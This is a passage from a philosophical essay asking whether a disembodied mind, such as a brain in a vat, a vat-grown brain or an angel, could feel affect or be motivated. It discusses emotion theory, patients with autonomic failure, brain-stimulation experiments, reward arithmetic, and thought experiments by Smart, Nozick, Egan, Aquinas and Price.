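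If he was right, he provided some support for premise 3, that affect requires a body or reward chemistry. To rule out affect in a brain in a vat, the argument needs the stronger version of that premise, that reward chemistry without a body is not enough.

James's thought experiment covers only what he called the standard emotions, which have obvious bodily signs. Affect also includes milder experiences, such as the satisfaction of finding the last word in a crossword, and it is hard to say which bodily symptom we would have to take away from that.

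Feeling a change in the body is also different from having one. Someone who has lost a leg may feel pain in the missing foot. Likewise, even if sorrow always feels like a heavy chest, a brain without a chest might still feel that heaviness.

### Bodies that no longer react

Illness and injury can cut off some of the body's signals to the brain, but others remain. Damasio and Damasio (2006), in *Minding the body*, describe several routes. Thin nerve fibres carry signals from the organs and tissues, mostly through the spinal cord. Other fibres carry signals from the muscles that move the skeleton. Molecules in the blood also act on parts of the brain without going through nerves.

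Pure autonomic failure, a disease that begins in middle age, interferes with the first route by damaging the nerves behind automatic responses such as a racing heart. When something alarming happens to people who have it, their bodies do not react as other people's do, so their brains have much less to detect.

Heims, Critchley and colleagues (2004), in *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback*, gave these patients the Iowa Gambling Task, the card game that Damasio's group used to test his theory. The patients did as well as healthy people at the game, at recognising emotions in faces and at working out what others were thinking. They did worse only on a test of attributing emotions. The researchers thought this test might depend more on the patients' own feelings, but said the result needed confirming.

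The card game result is a problem for the simplest version of Damasio's theory, which is that the ventromedial patients lost money because they lacked bodily reactions. People with autonomic failure also lack normal reactions but play well, so the ventromedial patients probably lost for some other reason.

The card game does not show how the patients felt. *Neuroanatomical basis for first- and second-order representations of bodily states* (Critchley, Mathias and Dolan, 2001) reports subtle impairments in the emotional responses of people with the disease. Their brain activity also differed from other people's in areas thought to map the state of the body. In *Pure Autonomic Failure*, a note to one of her books, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett concludes from such studies that the patients' affect is normal or very nearly normal. She thinks their brains keep predicting what their bodies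 will do, and that their feelings come mainly from these predictions, which the body no longer corrects.

A defender of James can reply that the patients still get plenty of signals from the body. Their muscles tense, their faces frown, and their blood carries chemical messages to the brain.

A spinal injury can block signals to the brain from the muscles, the skin and many of the organs below the injury. Barrett, citing a 2004 study by Cobos and colleagues, says such injuries reduce the intensity of affect very little. These patients still have feeling in their faces, and their brains still receive signals through the vagus nerve, which bypasses the spinal cord, and through chemicals in the blood.

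A person with damage to the insula on both sides of the brain could still have some feeling of the body, even though many of the body's signals arrive there. One influential proposal is that the front of the insula brings together all feelings from the body, including emotions, so losing it on both sides should remove them. But Gallagher (2024), in *Phenomenology and interoception*, points out that later studies found a much wider network behind people's sense of their bodies, and that signals from the skin are another source of interoception.

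All of these patients still receive some signals from the body, and someone could argue that those signals are enough to produce their emotions. But if an emotion consisted entirely of feeling the body react, we would expect people who lose much of the reaction to lose much of the emotion. From this evidence, they seem to lose only a little.

### Simulating a reaction

Damasio can explain why these patients lose so little. His as-if body loop lets the brain simulate a bodily reaction that the body does not produce. According to Damasio and Damasio, the loop would work through links between areas that trigger an emotion, such as the amygdala for fear, and areas that map the body, such as the insula. The amygdala can therefore change the map directly, and the person feels the change as if it had happened in the body.

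A map that helps control blood pressure has to be accurate, since a mistake could be fatal. Damasio and Damasio argue that a map used for feeling an emotion can be rougher, as long as it is clear enough to tell one emotion from another.

Mirror neurons have been cited as support for the as-if loop, the proposed process by which the brain simulates the bodily changes of an emotion without the body undergoing them. These cells in a monkey's brain become active when the monkey watches someone make a hand or mouth movement, as if it were making the movement itself. This shows that a brain can represent a bodily state that its own body is not in. The support is indirect, though, because the experiments were about movements, not emotions.

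Heims and colleagues also suggest that their patients might rely on as-if representations, in which the brain simulates bodily reactions. Since the disease began late in life, the patients had already learned how to behave in most situations, and simulation might have been enough to maintain that behaviour. Someone who had never had normal bodily reactions might do much worse.

The as-if loop reconciles Damasio's theory with the card game result, but it makes the strong version of premise 3 harder to defend, since a brain in a vat might use the loop too. However, people with autonomic failure still get signals from their muscles and blood that could keep the simulation roughly accurate, while a brain in a vat with no inputs would get no such signals.

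### The flying man

Philosophers have tried to imagine losing every signal at once. The physician and philosopher Avicenna asked his readers to suppose that a man comes into existence fully formed, hovering in air that does not press on him. The man cannot see anything outside himself, and his limbs do not touch each other. Avicenna thought that this man would still be certain that he existed, but not that he had limbs, internal organs or a brain. Avicenna concluded that the self is distinct from the body.

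Gallagher doubts that the flying man has lost as much as Avicenna supposed. The thought experiment removes sight and touch, but his heart still beats and he still breathes. In sensory deprivation experiments, interoception often becomes stronger. So the man might notice his heartbeat, and he would presumably get hungry if he hovered for long enough.

If we change the story so that he has no interoception either, we can't assume, as Avicenna did, that the rest of his mind would remain perfect. Gallagher notes that disturbances of interoception often go with dissociation, in which people feel detached from themselves or their surroundings, and that people in sensory deprivation experiments often hallucinate.

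The man might also feel that he had a body, even without signals from it. When researchers numb a person's arm, the person may feel a phantom arm in its place, or one that seems swollen or shrunken. Some people born without a limb have phantoms too. Gallagher is unsure whether a brain with no bodily input at all would develop a phantom body. If it did, a disembodied mind could have emotions even if James is right that emotions feel bodily.

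Avicenna's story also leaves out motivation. He says that the man "must then reflect" on whether he exists as soon as he appears, but not why the man would bother. Even if we accept that the man would know he existed, he might not care.

### What a vat would have to do

The brain in a vat is a more recent version of the same idea. Philosophers first used it to ask how we can know that the world is real. Some later used it to argue that the body contributes nothing essential to experience. They said that a brain in a vat of nutrients would have exactly your experiences if it received exactly the signals your brain is receiving now.

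Thompson and Cosmelli's *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* (2011) quotes Damasio's answer from *Descartes' Error*. Damasio accepted that a brain might have "some mind" if someone fed realistic signals into its cut nerves. But he argued that this would mean building a substitute for the body, which would confirm that a normal mind needs bodily inputs. He also doubted that the signals would match those a real body sends when the brain is judging something to be good or bad.

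Supplying the right signals to a brain in a vat is difficult because the brain causes many of the signals it receives. Suppose the brain belonged to the woman whose colleague disappeared with her money. When she remembers him, her brain sends out commands that would make her heart pound. The vat has to detect those commands, calculate what her heart would have done and send back the matching signals, which then affect what she thinks next. The technician can't use a recording, because nobody knows in advance when she will remember him.

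The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro finds Damasio's position confused. He asks why the brain would not have a normal mind if the vat can copy the body's signals exactly. If the vat can't, he argues, Damasio has only denied that the thought experiment is possible. Thompson and Cosmelli reply that identical inputs would not guarantee identical brain states, because the brain generates much of its own activity and a tiny initial difference can grow into a large one.

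This explains why the woman's brain might come to differ from an exact copy still in a body, but not why her mind would be abnormal. Two people with bodies also differ, and both can have normal minds.

Cosmelli and Thompson (2010), in *Embodiment or Envatment?*, give a fuller version of Damasio's argument by working out what the vat would need to do. Blood flow to each part of a living brain changes with that part's activity, so to keep the brain alive, the vat would need a circulation that responds in the same way. The brain also controls its own fuel supply. When it needs more glucose, it can make the adrenal glands release cortisol and adrenaline, which help raise blood glucose, and the cortisol then acts back on the brain. The vat would need a substitute for those glands, or at least some way to do what they do.

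The vat also has to supply experiences of a world. When the brain gives the command to look left, the signals in its optic nerves have to change exactly as they would if eyes had moved. Cosmelli and Thompson find it hard to see how a supercomputer could do this by stimulating nerve endings. They think engineers would have to give the brain real sense organs and parts it could move.

By this point the vat regulates itself, senses its surroundings and acts on them under the brain's control. Cosmelli and Thompson conclude that, unless someone shows otherwise, we should assume any vat that worked would be a body, though not necessarily one made of flesh.

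The first half of this argument is more convincing than the second. A brain that did not get glucose when it needed it would soon stop working. But it would need artificial eyes and limbs only if we assume it should have the same experiences as an ordinary person. A brain could have strange, dim or dreamlike experiences and still prefer one thing to another. Thompson and Cosmelli accept that whether a brain could be conscious with less realistic signals is an open question.

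Even if their whole argument succeeds, it does not support the claim that a disembodied mind would have no motivation. If the vat counts as a body, the woman's mind is not disembodied, and premise 4, that a disembodied mind has neither a body nor reward chemistry, is false of her. If we take the vat away, her brain dies. Neither case gives us a conscious mind that has no body and therefore wants nothing.

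### The television and the transmitter

Thompson and Cosmelli also make the stronger claim that the body is part of what consciousness is made of. They compare a brain without a body to a stomach without one. Even if the stomach went through all the same internal changes, it would not be digesting anything.

The comparison with digestion assumes part of what it is meant to show. Digestion involves food by definition, so a stomach without food can't be digesting. Whether pain or sorrow involves a body in the same way is the question in dispute, and phantom pain suggests that it may not.

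In *Spreading the Joy?*, the philosopher Andy Clark (2009) distinguishes what drives a process from what makes it up. The picture on his television depends from moment to moment on the signal the set receives, but that does not make the transmitter part of the machinery that produces the picture. Likewise, a pounding heart may affect how frightened someone feels without being part of the fear.

Clark does not think the brain in a vat proves that the body is unimportant, because the vat would be doing everything the body does. Similarly, a brain that had lost the area it uses to see motion could still see things move if a vat did that area's work. Nobody would conclude that the area plays no part in how the rest of us see motion. At the extreme, a single nerve cell in a sufficiently complicated vat could be part of a system that thinks, but we would not conclude that the cell does all the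 thinking.

His distinction is helpful, but it doesn't settle whether a disembodied mind could feel. Even if the body only causes feeling, a brain might feel nothing without it, just as a television shows no picture without a separate transmitter. We need to know whether something else could supply the body's signals, or whether the brain could produce the feeling by itself.

Some philosophers think that only a body can produce some experiences. Alva Noë suggests that rolling a wine across the tongue may be the only biologically possible way to produce its exact flavour. Clark compares this to an orchestra that cannot play in a certain way without its conductor. Perhaps the brain likewise cannot go through all the changes involved in grief without a body to guide it. The patients with autonomic failure are some evidence against this, since their brains seem to produce most of an emotion without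 the usual reactions of the heart and blood vessels.

Clark's own reason for placing consciousness in the head is timing. Experience may depend on groups of brain cells firing together to within a few thousandths of a second, and the body is too slow to take part. Muscles pass on slow changes but smooth out fast ones, much as a wall lets through the bass from a neighbour's stereo and blocks the treble. So the body can influence experience but can't be part of the system that produces it.

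Thompson and Cosmelli object that this explains, at most, how particular experiences come and go in someone who is already conscious. They argue that being conscious at all depends on slower processes that keep the whole body alive. Their objection seems especially relevant to affect. A bad mood can last all afternoon, so there is less reason to think a hormone is too slow to be part of it. But Clark could answer that the hormone only alters the fast activity the person feels.

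In *Embodiment, Consciousness, and Neurophenomenology*, the philosopher Robert Rupert accepts that unconscious bodily processes influence experience, but denies that citing them explains why an experience feels the way it does. A cause also need not resemble its effect. An explosion, for example, does not look like whatever set it off. So even if fear feels like a pounding heart, we can't infer from the feeling that a heart must be pounding.

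The brain also differs from a television in that it is always active, whereas a television shows nothing until a signal arrives. Cosmelli and Thompson cite an estimate that the brain needs no more than 1 percent of its energy to respond to demands from the environment. They attribute the rest to the brain constantly regulating itself and the body. But the figure also gives us some reason to expect that a brain would stay active after its inputs stopped, if something kept it alive.

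### A brain that never had a body

The woman whose colleague robbed her would still have her memories and learned goals in the vat, but a brain grown in a vat from the start would have neither.

Barrett thinks a brain born in a vat would have no mind. In *This is how your brain makes your mind*, Barrett (2021) argues that brains evolved to regulate bodies by anticipating what the body will need and trying to provide it in time. Affect, in her account, is a quick summary of what the brain believes about the body's condition. A brain in a vat would have no organs to regulate and no bodily sensations to interpret, and she writes that "it could not construct value or affect."

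This is close to the result in Keramati and Gutkin's model, where an animal that regulates nothing gets no reward from meeting its needs. Barrett says a mind needs something *like* a body, with many systems to coordinate in a changing world. Like Cosmelli and Thompson, she does not insist that it be biological.

Barrett's theory has a different consequence for a brain removed in adulthood. If affect summarises what the brain believes about the body, it can continue as long as those beliefs do, even if they are false. The woman's brain might go on predicting a heartbeat for some time after losing the heart. Barrett says something similar about people with autonomic failure, so her view gives the woman a fair chance of still feeling something.

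It is less clear that Barrett is right about the brain born in a vat. Brains evolved to regulate bodies, but that does not show that they can do nothing else. Such a brain would also have at least its own supply of glucose and oxygen to regulate. If the vat let it control that supply, the brain and vat together would begin to look like Barrett's "something like a body". Her conclusion would be more plausible if the vat controlled everything automatically, because the brain would then have much less to do.

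Some people born without a limb still feel a phantom of it, which suggests that the brain does not learn its whole map of the body from experience. A brain grown in a vat might therefore have some sense of a body from the start. However, these people had the rest of a body while their brains were developing, and they could see other people's limbs.

Another problem with imagining a vat-grown brain as a normal one without memories is that the body helps to build the brain, as Cosmelli and Thompson point out. In an embryo, the brain and spinal cord form in response to signals from neighbouring tissue. Later, hormones such as testosterone, oestrogen and leptin affect which connections nerve cells make. Small muscle twitches during sleep help to organise the part of the cortex that maps the body. In one set of experiments, researchers let infant ferrets hear sounds as if through adult ears, and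 found that changes in how the young brain represents the location of sounds seemed to come entirely from the growth of the ears.

A technician could try to supply all these influences artificially. Without them, the result might be too unlike a human brain for us to learn much from it. If it showed no preferences, for example, we could not tell whether it lacked motivation because it had no body or because its circuits for motivation had never formed.

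### Where the surgeon cuts

Gallagher also objects that feeding the right signals into the nerves of a brain in a vat would leave out the effects that a living body has on the brain's hormones and neurotransmitters. For hormones, this is a good objection to a vat that supplies only electrical signals. But a technician could add cortisol, ghrelin or leptin to the fluid, since these chemicals normally reach the brain through the blood.

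The brain makes its own neurotransmitters. If a surgeon cuts below the brainstem, the woman keeps her opioid hotspots and the dopamine cells in her midbrain. But Gallagher expects the brain to start changing as soon as it loses the body, so the dopamine cells might not behave normally.

Removing only the cortex would leave the dopamine cells behind. But Thompson and Cosmelli note that the brainstem and thalamus seem crucial for being conscious at all, as opposed to being conscious of a particular thing. An isolated cortex that did nothing might not be conscious, so it would be a poor example of a conscious mind without motivation.

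A brain grown in a vat could have the same dopamine cells as the woman's, but no memory of the smell of coffee to set off "wanting". It might still have innate preferences. If its circuits had developed normally and the vat sent it the signals a tongue would send, it might react to sweetness as newborn babies do.

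## Would artificial euphoria give a brain in a vat a reason to act?

A technician who could imitate the signals from a tongue could also skip them and produce pleasure directly. Suppose the woman whose colleague robbed her is now a brain in a vat, and an electric current keeps her euphoric. If she still does nothing, a lack of feeling can't explain it.

The technician could leave the current on permanently, so that she feels the same whatever she does. Or he could set it to flow only while the vat detects, from her brain activity, that she is silently reciting a certain poem. She might feel equally good under both arrangements, but they would affect her motivation very differently.

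### Bliss whatever she does

In the constant case, let the reward be 1 at every step and let γ, the number that discounts later rewards, be 0.9. The bliss is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, whether she recites the poem, does sums or lets her mind wander. Once she has come to expect it, the prediction error is also the same for each activity, 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. If the current is her only source of reward, she has no motive to do one thing rather than another.

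Now suppose a fault in the equipment means that each time she recites the poem, there is a 10 percent chance that the current will fail for good. If she recites it at every step out of habit, the bliss is worth V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, where one 0.9 is γ and the other is the chance that the current keeps running. So V is 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3. Reciting the poem only once would reduce the total from 10 to 9.1. She therefore has a motive to avoid reciting it, but still none to prefer doing sums to daydreaming.

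She would also have to know about the fault, and she could not learn about it by trial and error. Her first bad result would be the end of the bliss, with a prediction error of −10, and by then it would be too late to protect the bliss. A brain that learned only from its errors would go on reciting, so someone would have to warn her, or she would have to work it out.

Constant bliss does not remove motives she already has. Suppose remembering her childhood is worth 0.2 to her at each step and doing sums is worth nothing. Without the current, a life of memories is worth 2 and a life of sums is worth 0. With the current, they are worth 12 and 10. The difference is still 2, so she should still prefer her memories. The current would make her indifferent only if it erased that difference, perhaps because she already felt as good as a brain can feel.

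The reward in these calculations is a number and need not match felt pleasure. In a real brain, a constant current might not produce constant pleasure. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) mentions a man with Parkinson's disease who found that switching his implant on and off gave him a "morphine like" sensation. If he enjoyed the switching itself, a steady current might have given him little pleasure.

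A steady supply of dopamine does not seem to produce steady "wanting" either. Berridge describes rats whose dopamine stayed high for an hour after an injection of amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens. Their "wanting" surged when a cue for a reward appeared, and faded within a minute or so after the cue disappeared. If the woman's technician flooded her brain with dopamine, she might not be drawn to anything until she saw or imagined something that appealed to her.

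### Bliss she has to earn

If the current flows only while she recites the poem, the results are different. The table shows the total value of three ways of behaving.

| | Constant current | Current only while reciting |
|---|---|---|
| Always recites | 10 | 10 |
| Pauses for one step, then always recites | 10 | 9 |
| Never recites | 10 | 0 |

A woman who always recites gets the same pleasure under both arrangements. Once she has learned what to expect, reciting produces no prediction error under either. But if she pauses when the current depends on her reciting, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. Stopping would be worse, so she has a motive to keep going.

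So pleasure motivates by differing between options, and the difference can be small. If the technician gave her a faint pleasure worth 0.1 while she recited the poem and nothing otherwise, a lifetime of reciting would be worth only 1. She would enjoy herself far less than a woman in constant bliss but, unlike her, would have a motive to recite.

### Rats at the lever

The best-known experiments on artificial reward used the second arrangement. In the early 1950s, the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner were implanting electrodes in rats' brains. Other researchers had found a brain site where stimulation made animals avoid whatever had triggered it, and Olds recalled wanting to know whether animals might seek stimulation at other sites. In one rat, the electrode missed its target. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, Olds noticed that this rat kept returning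 to the part of an open space where it had received the current. He and Milner, who published the discovery in 1954, quickly built an apparatus that let a rat switch on the current for itself, and the rat worked very persistently to get it. They never established exactly where the electrode was, though an X-ray suggested it was in or near the septal area, a region deep in the front of the brain.

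Later researchers found that rats pressed a lever especially vigorously to stimulate the medial forebrain bundle, a fibre tract linking the midbrain with the front of the brain. Some chose the stimulation over food even when it meant starving.

Berridge suspects that the electrodes produced a great deal of "wanting" in the rats and perhaps not much pleasure. Free bursts of current from such electrodes also made rats eat, drink or mate. When he and a colleague tested the idea, the current made rats eager to eat but did not increase their pleasure reactions to food. *Dopamine and Beyond* describes another clue, the priming effect, in which a rat that has just received a strongly rewarding burst of current works harder for the next one. If the current simply satisfied the rat, we would expect a pause. But eating one salted peanut can also make a person reach for another, and peanuts are pleasant,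 so the priming effect does not rule out pleasure.

Unlike these rats, those in *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* did not have to press anything. Researchers stimulated their medial forebrain bundle continuously for up to six weeks. The rats lost weight at first, but their weight stabilised within one to three weeks and then rose while the stimulation continued. The researchers said this refuted the old idea that the reward of such stimulation overrides the need to eat.

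That goes a little too far, because the rats that starved had to choose between eating and pressing the lever. The rats with the continuous current could eat without losing any of it, so they had no reason to neglect their food, even if they enjoyed the current just as much. This fits the arithmetic, since a constant reward doesn't change the value of a meal. However, the two kinds of experiment also used different patterns of current, and a rat's weight doesn't show whether it feels euphoric.

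### Patients who held the switch

People can describe what the current feels like, but their descriptions do not always settle the question. In 1972, the psychiatrist Robert Heath studied B-19, a 24-year-old man with epilepsy who had been hospitalized repeatedly for suicidal depression. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to "Cure" Homosexuality* reports that Heath put electrodes into several parts of B-19's brain and sometimes let him control the current. B-19 stimulated his septal region 1,200 times in one three-hour session, about once every nine seconds, and 1,500 times on another occasion. He protested whenever Heath took the device away.

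B-19 said that he felt pleasure, alertness and warmth. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) also mentions euphoria, relaxation, confidence and sexual motivation. These reports are evidence of real pleasure, but he may have told the researchers what he thought they wanted to hear. They were using the stimulation to try to change his sexual orientation, and he was in police custody when he agreed to take part. His protests and constant pressing could mean that each burst felt wonderful or that it mainly made him want another.

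Some other evidence from the same period suggests that stimulation causes "wanting". The abstract of *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, a study of two patients, concludes that people will stimulate themselves at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society* describes a man with narcolepsy who carried a stimulator with a built-in counter for 17 weeks. The button he pressed most made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm. He never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious, so some of his pressing may have been an attempt to reach it. According to *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes*, Heath reported in 1964 that septal stimulation had sexually aroused 54 patients to varying degrees but never produced an orgasm. The paper adds that researchers still disagree about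 whether such stimulation causes pleasure or only a craving for more.

Doctors implanted an electrode in the thalamus of a 48-year-old woman to treat chronic pain. Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues (1986), in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation*, report that the current also produced erotic sensations. According to Mind Hacks, at her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene. She developed an ulcer on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to make the current stronger. She continued even though stimulation disturbed her heart rhythm and made the left side of her body weak and numb.

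The woman found the sensations pleasant, so the current did more than produce "wanting". But she sometimes begged for help to limit her access to the device, then soon demanded it back. Someone who is simply enjoying herself does not usually ask other people to stop her. Her considered wish was to use the device less, and her "wanting" seems to have been stronger than that wish, even when the pursuit of pleasure was seriously harming her.

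In the two years before the report, she had frequent attacks of anxiety and long periods of almost complete inactivity. An artificial reward that depends on one action may therefore give someone a powerful motive for that action and very little motive for anything else. If a brain in a vat could switch on its own current by reciting a poem, it might recite the poem until the technician intervened. However, HedWeb's *Wirehead Hedonism*, which argues for lifelong bliss, says that people who have stimulated themselves in laboratories have not gone to the fatal extremes of the starving rats. Her case does not show how far most people would go.

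Pleasure can also come from a current that the patient does not control. In *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation*, researchers stimulated the amygdala of two patients, and both reported euphoria. One of them laughed and said he "could do this all day" while he felt as if he were floating over places from his childhood. At other settings, he saw a green landscape in his mind and repeatedly said he wanted to be there. The experience was very pleasant, but he still wanted something he did not have, so happiness had not made him indifferent.

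### Drowsy and restless euphoria

Heroin and mania can both make people feel wonderful, but they affect behaviour very differently. Someone who has just taken heroin may sit contentedly for an hour, while someone in a manic episode may sleep for only three hours, start a business and phone everyone she knows. Stimulants such as cocaine and amphetamine also tend to make people active and talkative. If euphoria alone determined how much people do, we would expect these states to resemble each other more.

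Reward chemistry may explain the difference. The review *The Role of Mu-Opioids for Reward and Threat Processing in Humans* links the receptors that heroin acts on to "liking". Stimulants raise dopamine, and *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reports that raising dopamine makes rats work harder for food. Berridge writes that L-DOPA, which increases dopamine, does not make healthy people report more pleasure.

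According to Berridge, at least 15 percent of Parkinson's patients who take drugs that directly stimulate certain dopamine receptors develop compulsions to gamble, shop, have sex or pursue a hobby. They do not seem to enjoy these activities more than before, and the compulsions usually fade when doctors reduce the dose. Ropinirole, which helped KD to find a job and take an interest in life again, is one of these drugs.

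Electrodes can have a similar effect. When doctors in Germany first switched on an electrode in a man's nucleus accumbens, he remarked that he was in Cologne and had never visited its cathedral. He visited it the day after his operation. Another patient became so talkative that nobody could interrupt her. With further stimulation, according to the doctors' report, she fell in love with two neurologists and tried to embrace and kiss people. The current seems to have made both patients ready to want something, though it did not specify what, and they found a target in their surroundings or thoughts.

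The contrast between heroin and stimulants is hard to interpret, though, because heroin also makes people drowsy. They may sit still because they are sedated, not because they are satisfied. Mania can be irritable and miserable as well as euphoric, and it involves more than dopamine. People addicted to heroin can also be extremely active when they need their next dose, because they then have much to gain by acting, whereas someone who has just taken the drug has little to gain by getting up.

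If the technician wanted the woman in the vat to be active, he would probably do better with dopamine and something to think about than with opioids. If he gave her only opioids, she might still care which state she was in, but prefer her present one to any other and see no need to act.

### The contented electrode operator

J. J. C. Smart imagined a similar case in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* after reading about Olds and Milner's rats. A bald man of the future has several electrodes in his skull, which give him the separate pleasures of sex, eating and drinking. He does his share of work at the office or factory, then goes home and switches on the electrodes for a few hours, with no bad after-effects. Smart was sure that such a man would be contented and enjoying himself, but less sure that we should call him happy.

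Smart's explanation was that "happy" is partly an evaluative word. When we call people happy, we also express approval of their way of being contented. We may know that we would be perfectly satisfied as electrode operators from tomorrow, and still be annoyed to hear today that someone was going to turn us into electrode operators, because today we want to write a book or get into a cricket team. Smart compared this to a cable car ride he once took up a steep mountain. When he bought the ticket, he knew he would soon regret it, but he would have been annoyed if someone had refused to sell it to him.

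So what we want now can differ from what we would want once the current was on. If we think the operator's life is a waste, we are judging whether his way of life is worth choosing, but that does not show that he lacks motivation. He needs at least one motive to work the switch, and he has enough others to do a day's work first.

Smart also took up the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's suggestion that to enjoy yourself is to do what you want to do and not want to do anything else. A man will not enjoy a round of golf if he keeps wishing he were filling in his tax forms. If Ryle is right, a brain that enjoys its constant euphoria must want to go on as it is. It favours one outcome over another, as premise 1 requires, but has nothing to do because it already has what it wants.

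A brain with no preferences and a brain in constant bliss could both be idle, and we couldn't tell them apart by watching them as long as the bliss was secure. If the technician reached for the switch, the brain with no preferences would not care, but the blissful brain would want to stop him if it understood what he was doing. If it could send him a message, it would have a motive to do so.

### Whether to plug in

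Robert Nozick described a more sophisticated vat in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). His experience machine stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank with electrodes on your head. You can choose years of experiences in advance, and once inside you will believe they are real. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life because we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not merely have the experience of it.

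People sometimes use Nozick's experience machine to show that pleasure is not all that matters to us, but the example tells us little about what would motivate someone inside the machine. A woman in it who thinks she is writing a novel will worry about the ending and be pleased when a chapter goes well. She has ordinary motives because her pleasures seem to her to depend on how well she writes. If everything is programmed in advance, including her choices, it is doubtful that she is really acting, because she lacks control over events even though she still has desires.

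The refusal to plug in is more relevant to premise 2, that favouring an outcome requires affect. Someone who turns down a lifetime of greater pleasure seems to favour something else, but she may be refusing because the thought of abandoning her real friends horrifies her now. Carruthers would say that this displeasure determines her choice. The example therefore shows that people can want something other than the greatest pleasure they expect to get, but not that they can want something without feeling.

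### Choosing what to enjoy

In *Reasons To Be Cheerful*, the science fiction writer Greg Egan (1997) imagines a man who feels constant joy, then no pleasure at all, and finally pleasures he can set for himself. Egan carefully works out how each condition might affect what someone does, though a story is not evidence about brains.

At twelve, the narrator has a brain tumour that releases large amounts of one of the brain's own opioids. He is happy almost all the time, even when he learns that he may die. He understands the danger but feels nothing worse than the thrill of a fairground ride. He stays active, running everywhere, reading about particle physics and writing computer games, and organised sport still bores him. The joy adds to his preferences without replacing them, just as the current raised the value of the woman's memories and sums by the same amount.

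The treatment that destroys the tumour also kills the cells that respond to this opioid, and he spends the next 18 years without pleasure. At thirty, he needs three hours to get out of bed after the alarm. He can still feel disgust, and after a week or more indoors without washing, it becomes strong enough to make him go out. Displeasure can motivate him because staying in and going out still feel different, though neither feels good.

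Surgeons then fill the dead parts of his brain with an artificial network based on the brains of 4,000 dead men. When he wakes up, he finds everyone beautiful and all food delicious. A researcher plays him music from every tradition, and he rates every piece at least 18 out of 20. At first he is overjoyed, but when he realises that he has no favourites, he is so dismayed that he asks the surgeon to switch the network off. She instead offers him mental controls that let him decide how much he enjoys each thing. He turns a piece by Beethoven down from about 19 to 10, and his delight fades as he listens.

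Now he has to decide what to like. He makes himself crave fruit because he does not want to die of a heart attack at 55. To fall in love, he turns his interest in everyone down to 3 or 4, then turns it up as a stranger looks around the bookshop where he works. When the controls are up, he wants to turn them up further, so he has set limits in advance. When she later leaves him, he knows he could make himself happy about it at once, but he lets himself grieve.

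The narrator could not have chosen his pleasures if he had been indifferent to everything. The network left him able to fear illness and death, because all 4,000 donors had feared them, and he still had memories of the boy he used to be. These fears and memories gave him a basis for setting the controls. If Egan had given him equal delight in every setting, and no fear or regret, the narrator would have had no motive to touch the controls, even though they would have let him want anything.

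## Minds without a brain

Premise 4, that a disembodied mind has neither a body nor reward chemistry, is true of a mind with no biology. We cannot learn directly from experiments on rats what would motivate such a mind, because it has no dopamine to block or restore. Belief in angels led people to ask this question centuries before anyone discovered dopamine.

### What an angel wants

The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas thought that everything tends towards some good, but in different ways. He explains this in New Advent's *Question 59. The will of the angels*, a translation of part of his *Summa Theologiae*. A plant tends towards what is good for it without knowing anything. An animal perceives particular good things, such as something sweet, and wants them. A being with an intellect understands goodness in general, and Aquinas called its tendency towards the good "will". Angels have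 intellects, so he concluded that they must have wills.

Aquinas's view of emotion was close to James's. In New Advent's *Question 22. The subject of the soul's passions*, he argues that a passion, strictly speaking, involves a bodily change, and repeats an old definition of anger as "a kindling of the blood about the heart". An angel has no blood, so it can't be angry in this sense. James thought that only cold perception would remain without the body, but Aquinas thought that the will would remain too, because it does not use a bodily organ. As an act of will, loving someone means wishing them well, and being glad means resting in a good one already has. He quotes Augustine, who wrote that the holy angels punish without anger and help the unhappy without sharing their misery.

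Suppose an angel warns a traveller that a bridge has collapsed, and is glad when he turns back. If the angel feels this gladness, it has affect without a body, so premise 3 is false. If it feels nothing, it still favours the traveller's safety, so premise 2 is false. Aquinas would reject the argument either way, but only someone who already thinks such an angel is possible has to agree with him.

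Aquinas also considered the objection that an angel would have nothing to want, since appetite seems to be a desire for what one lacks and the blessed angels lack nothing. He answered that appetite gets its name from seeking what we don't have, but also includes other attitudes, such as being glad of what we do have. This explains how an angel could prefer its present state to any other, like the brain in constant bliss, but not why it would do anything. The example of the traveller provides a reason to act, because a being with no needs of its own could still find plenty to do if it cared about the needs of others.

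Aquinas held that an angel's intellect and will are separate powers, because the intellect knows both good and bad things while the will aims only at the good. He therefore did not think that understanding alone would make an angel care. This fits the Tortoise's lesson to Achilles that a mind can accept every premise and still not move. Aquinas traced the will's tendency toward the good back to God, from whose will all things come. Without that part of his theology, his account describes what the tendency does but doesn't explain how a mind without a body could come to have it.

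### A world made of wishes

In his 1953 paper "Survival and the Idea of 'Another World'", the Oxford philosopher H. H. Price tried to show that we can at least imagine a life after death. The disembodied minds he described have wishes. According to the Society for Psychical Research's *Survival Theories and Speculations*, he pictured a world of mental images, governed by desire and the principles of Freudian psychology, which would be objective fact to those who experienced it.

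In *Extract 4*, Gier (2012) quotes Price's claim that a family of related images "would make a pretty good object". A tiger in a dream, for example, has a head, a tail and stripes, and it can chase the dreamer through a forest. Price thought the dead might find a world of such images so convincing that they would have trouble believing they had died.

If a baker died and found himself in this world, his memories would provide the images of his oven and his street, and his wishes would arrange them. New World Encyclopedia's *H. H. Price* explains that both the images and the desires that shape them come from a person's physical life. The baker would want to bake because he had been hungry, needed money and enjoyed praise for his bread. Like a brain removed from its body in adulthood, he would have wishes formed during his life in a body. A mind that had never had a body would start without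 such wishes.

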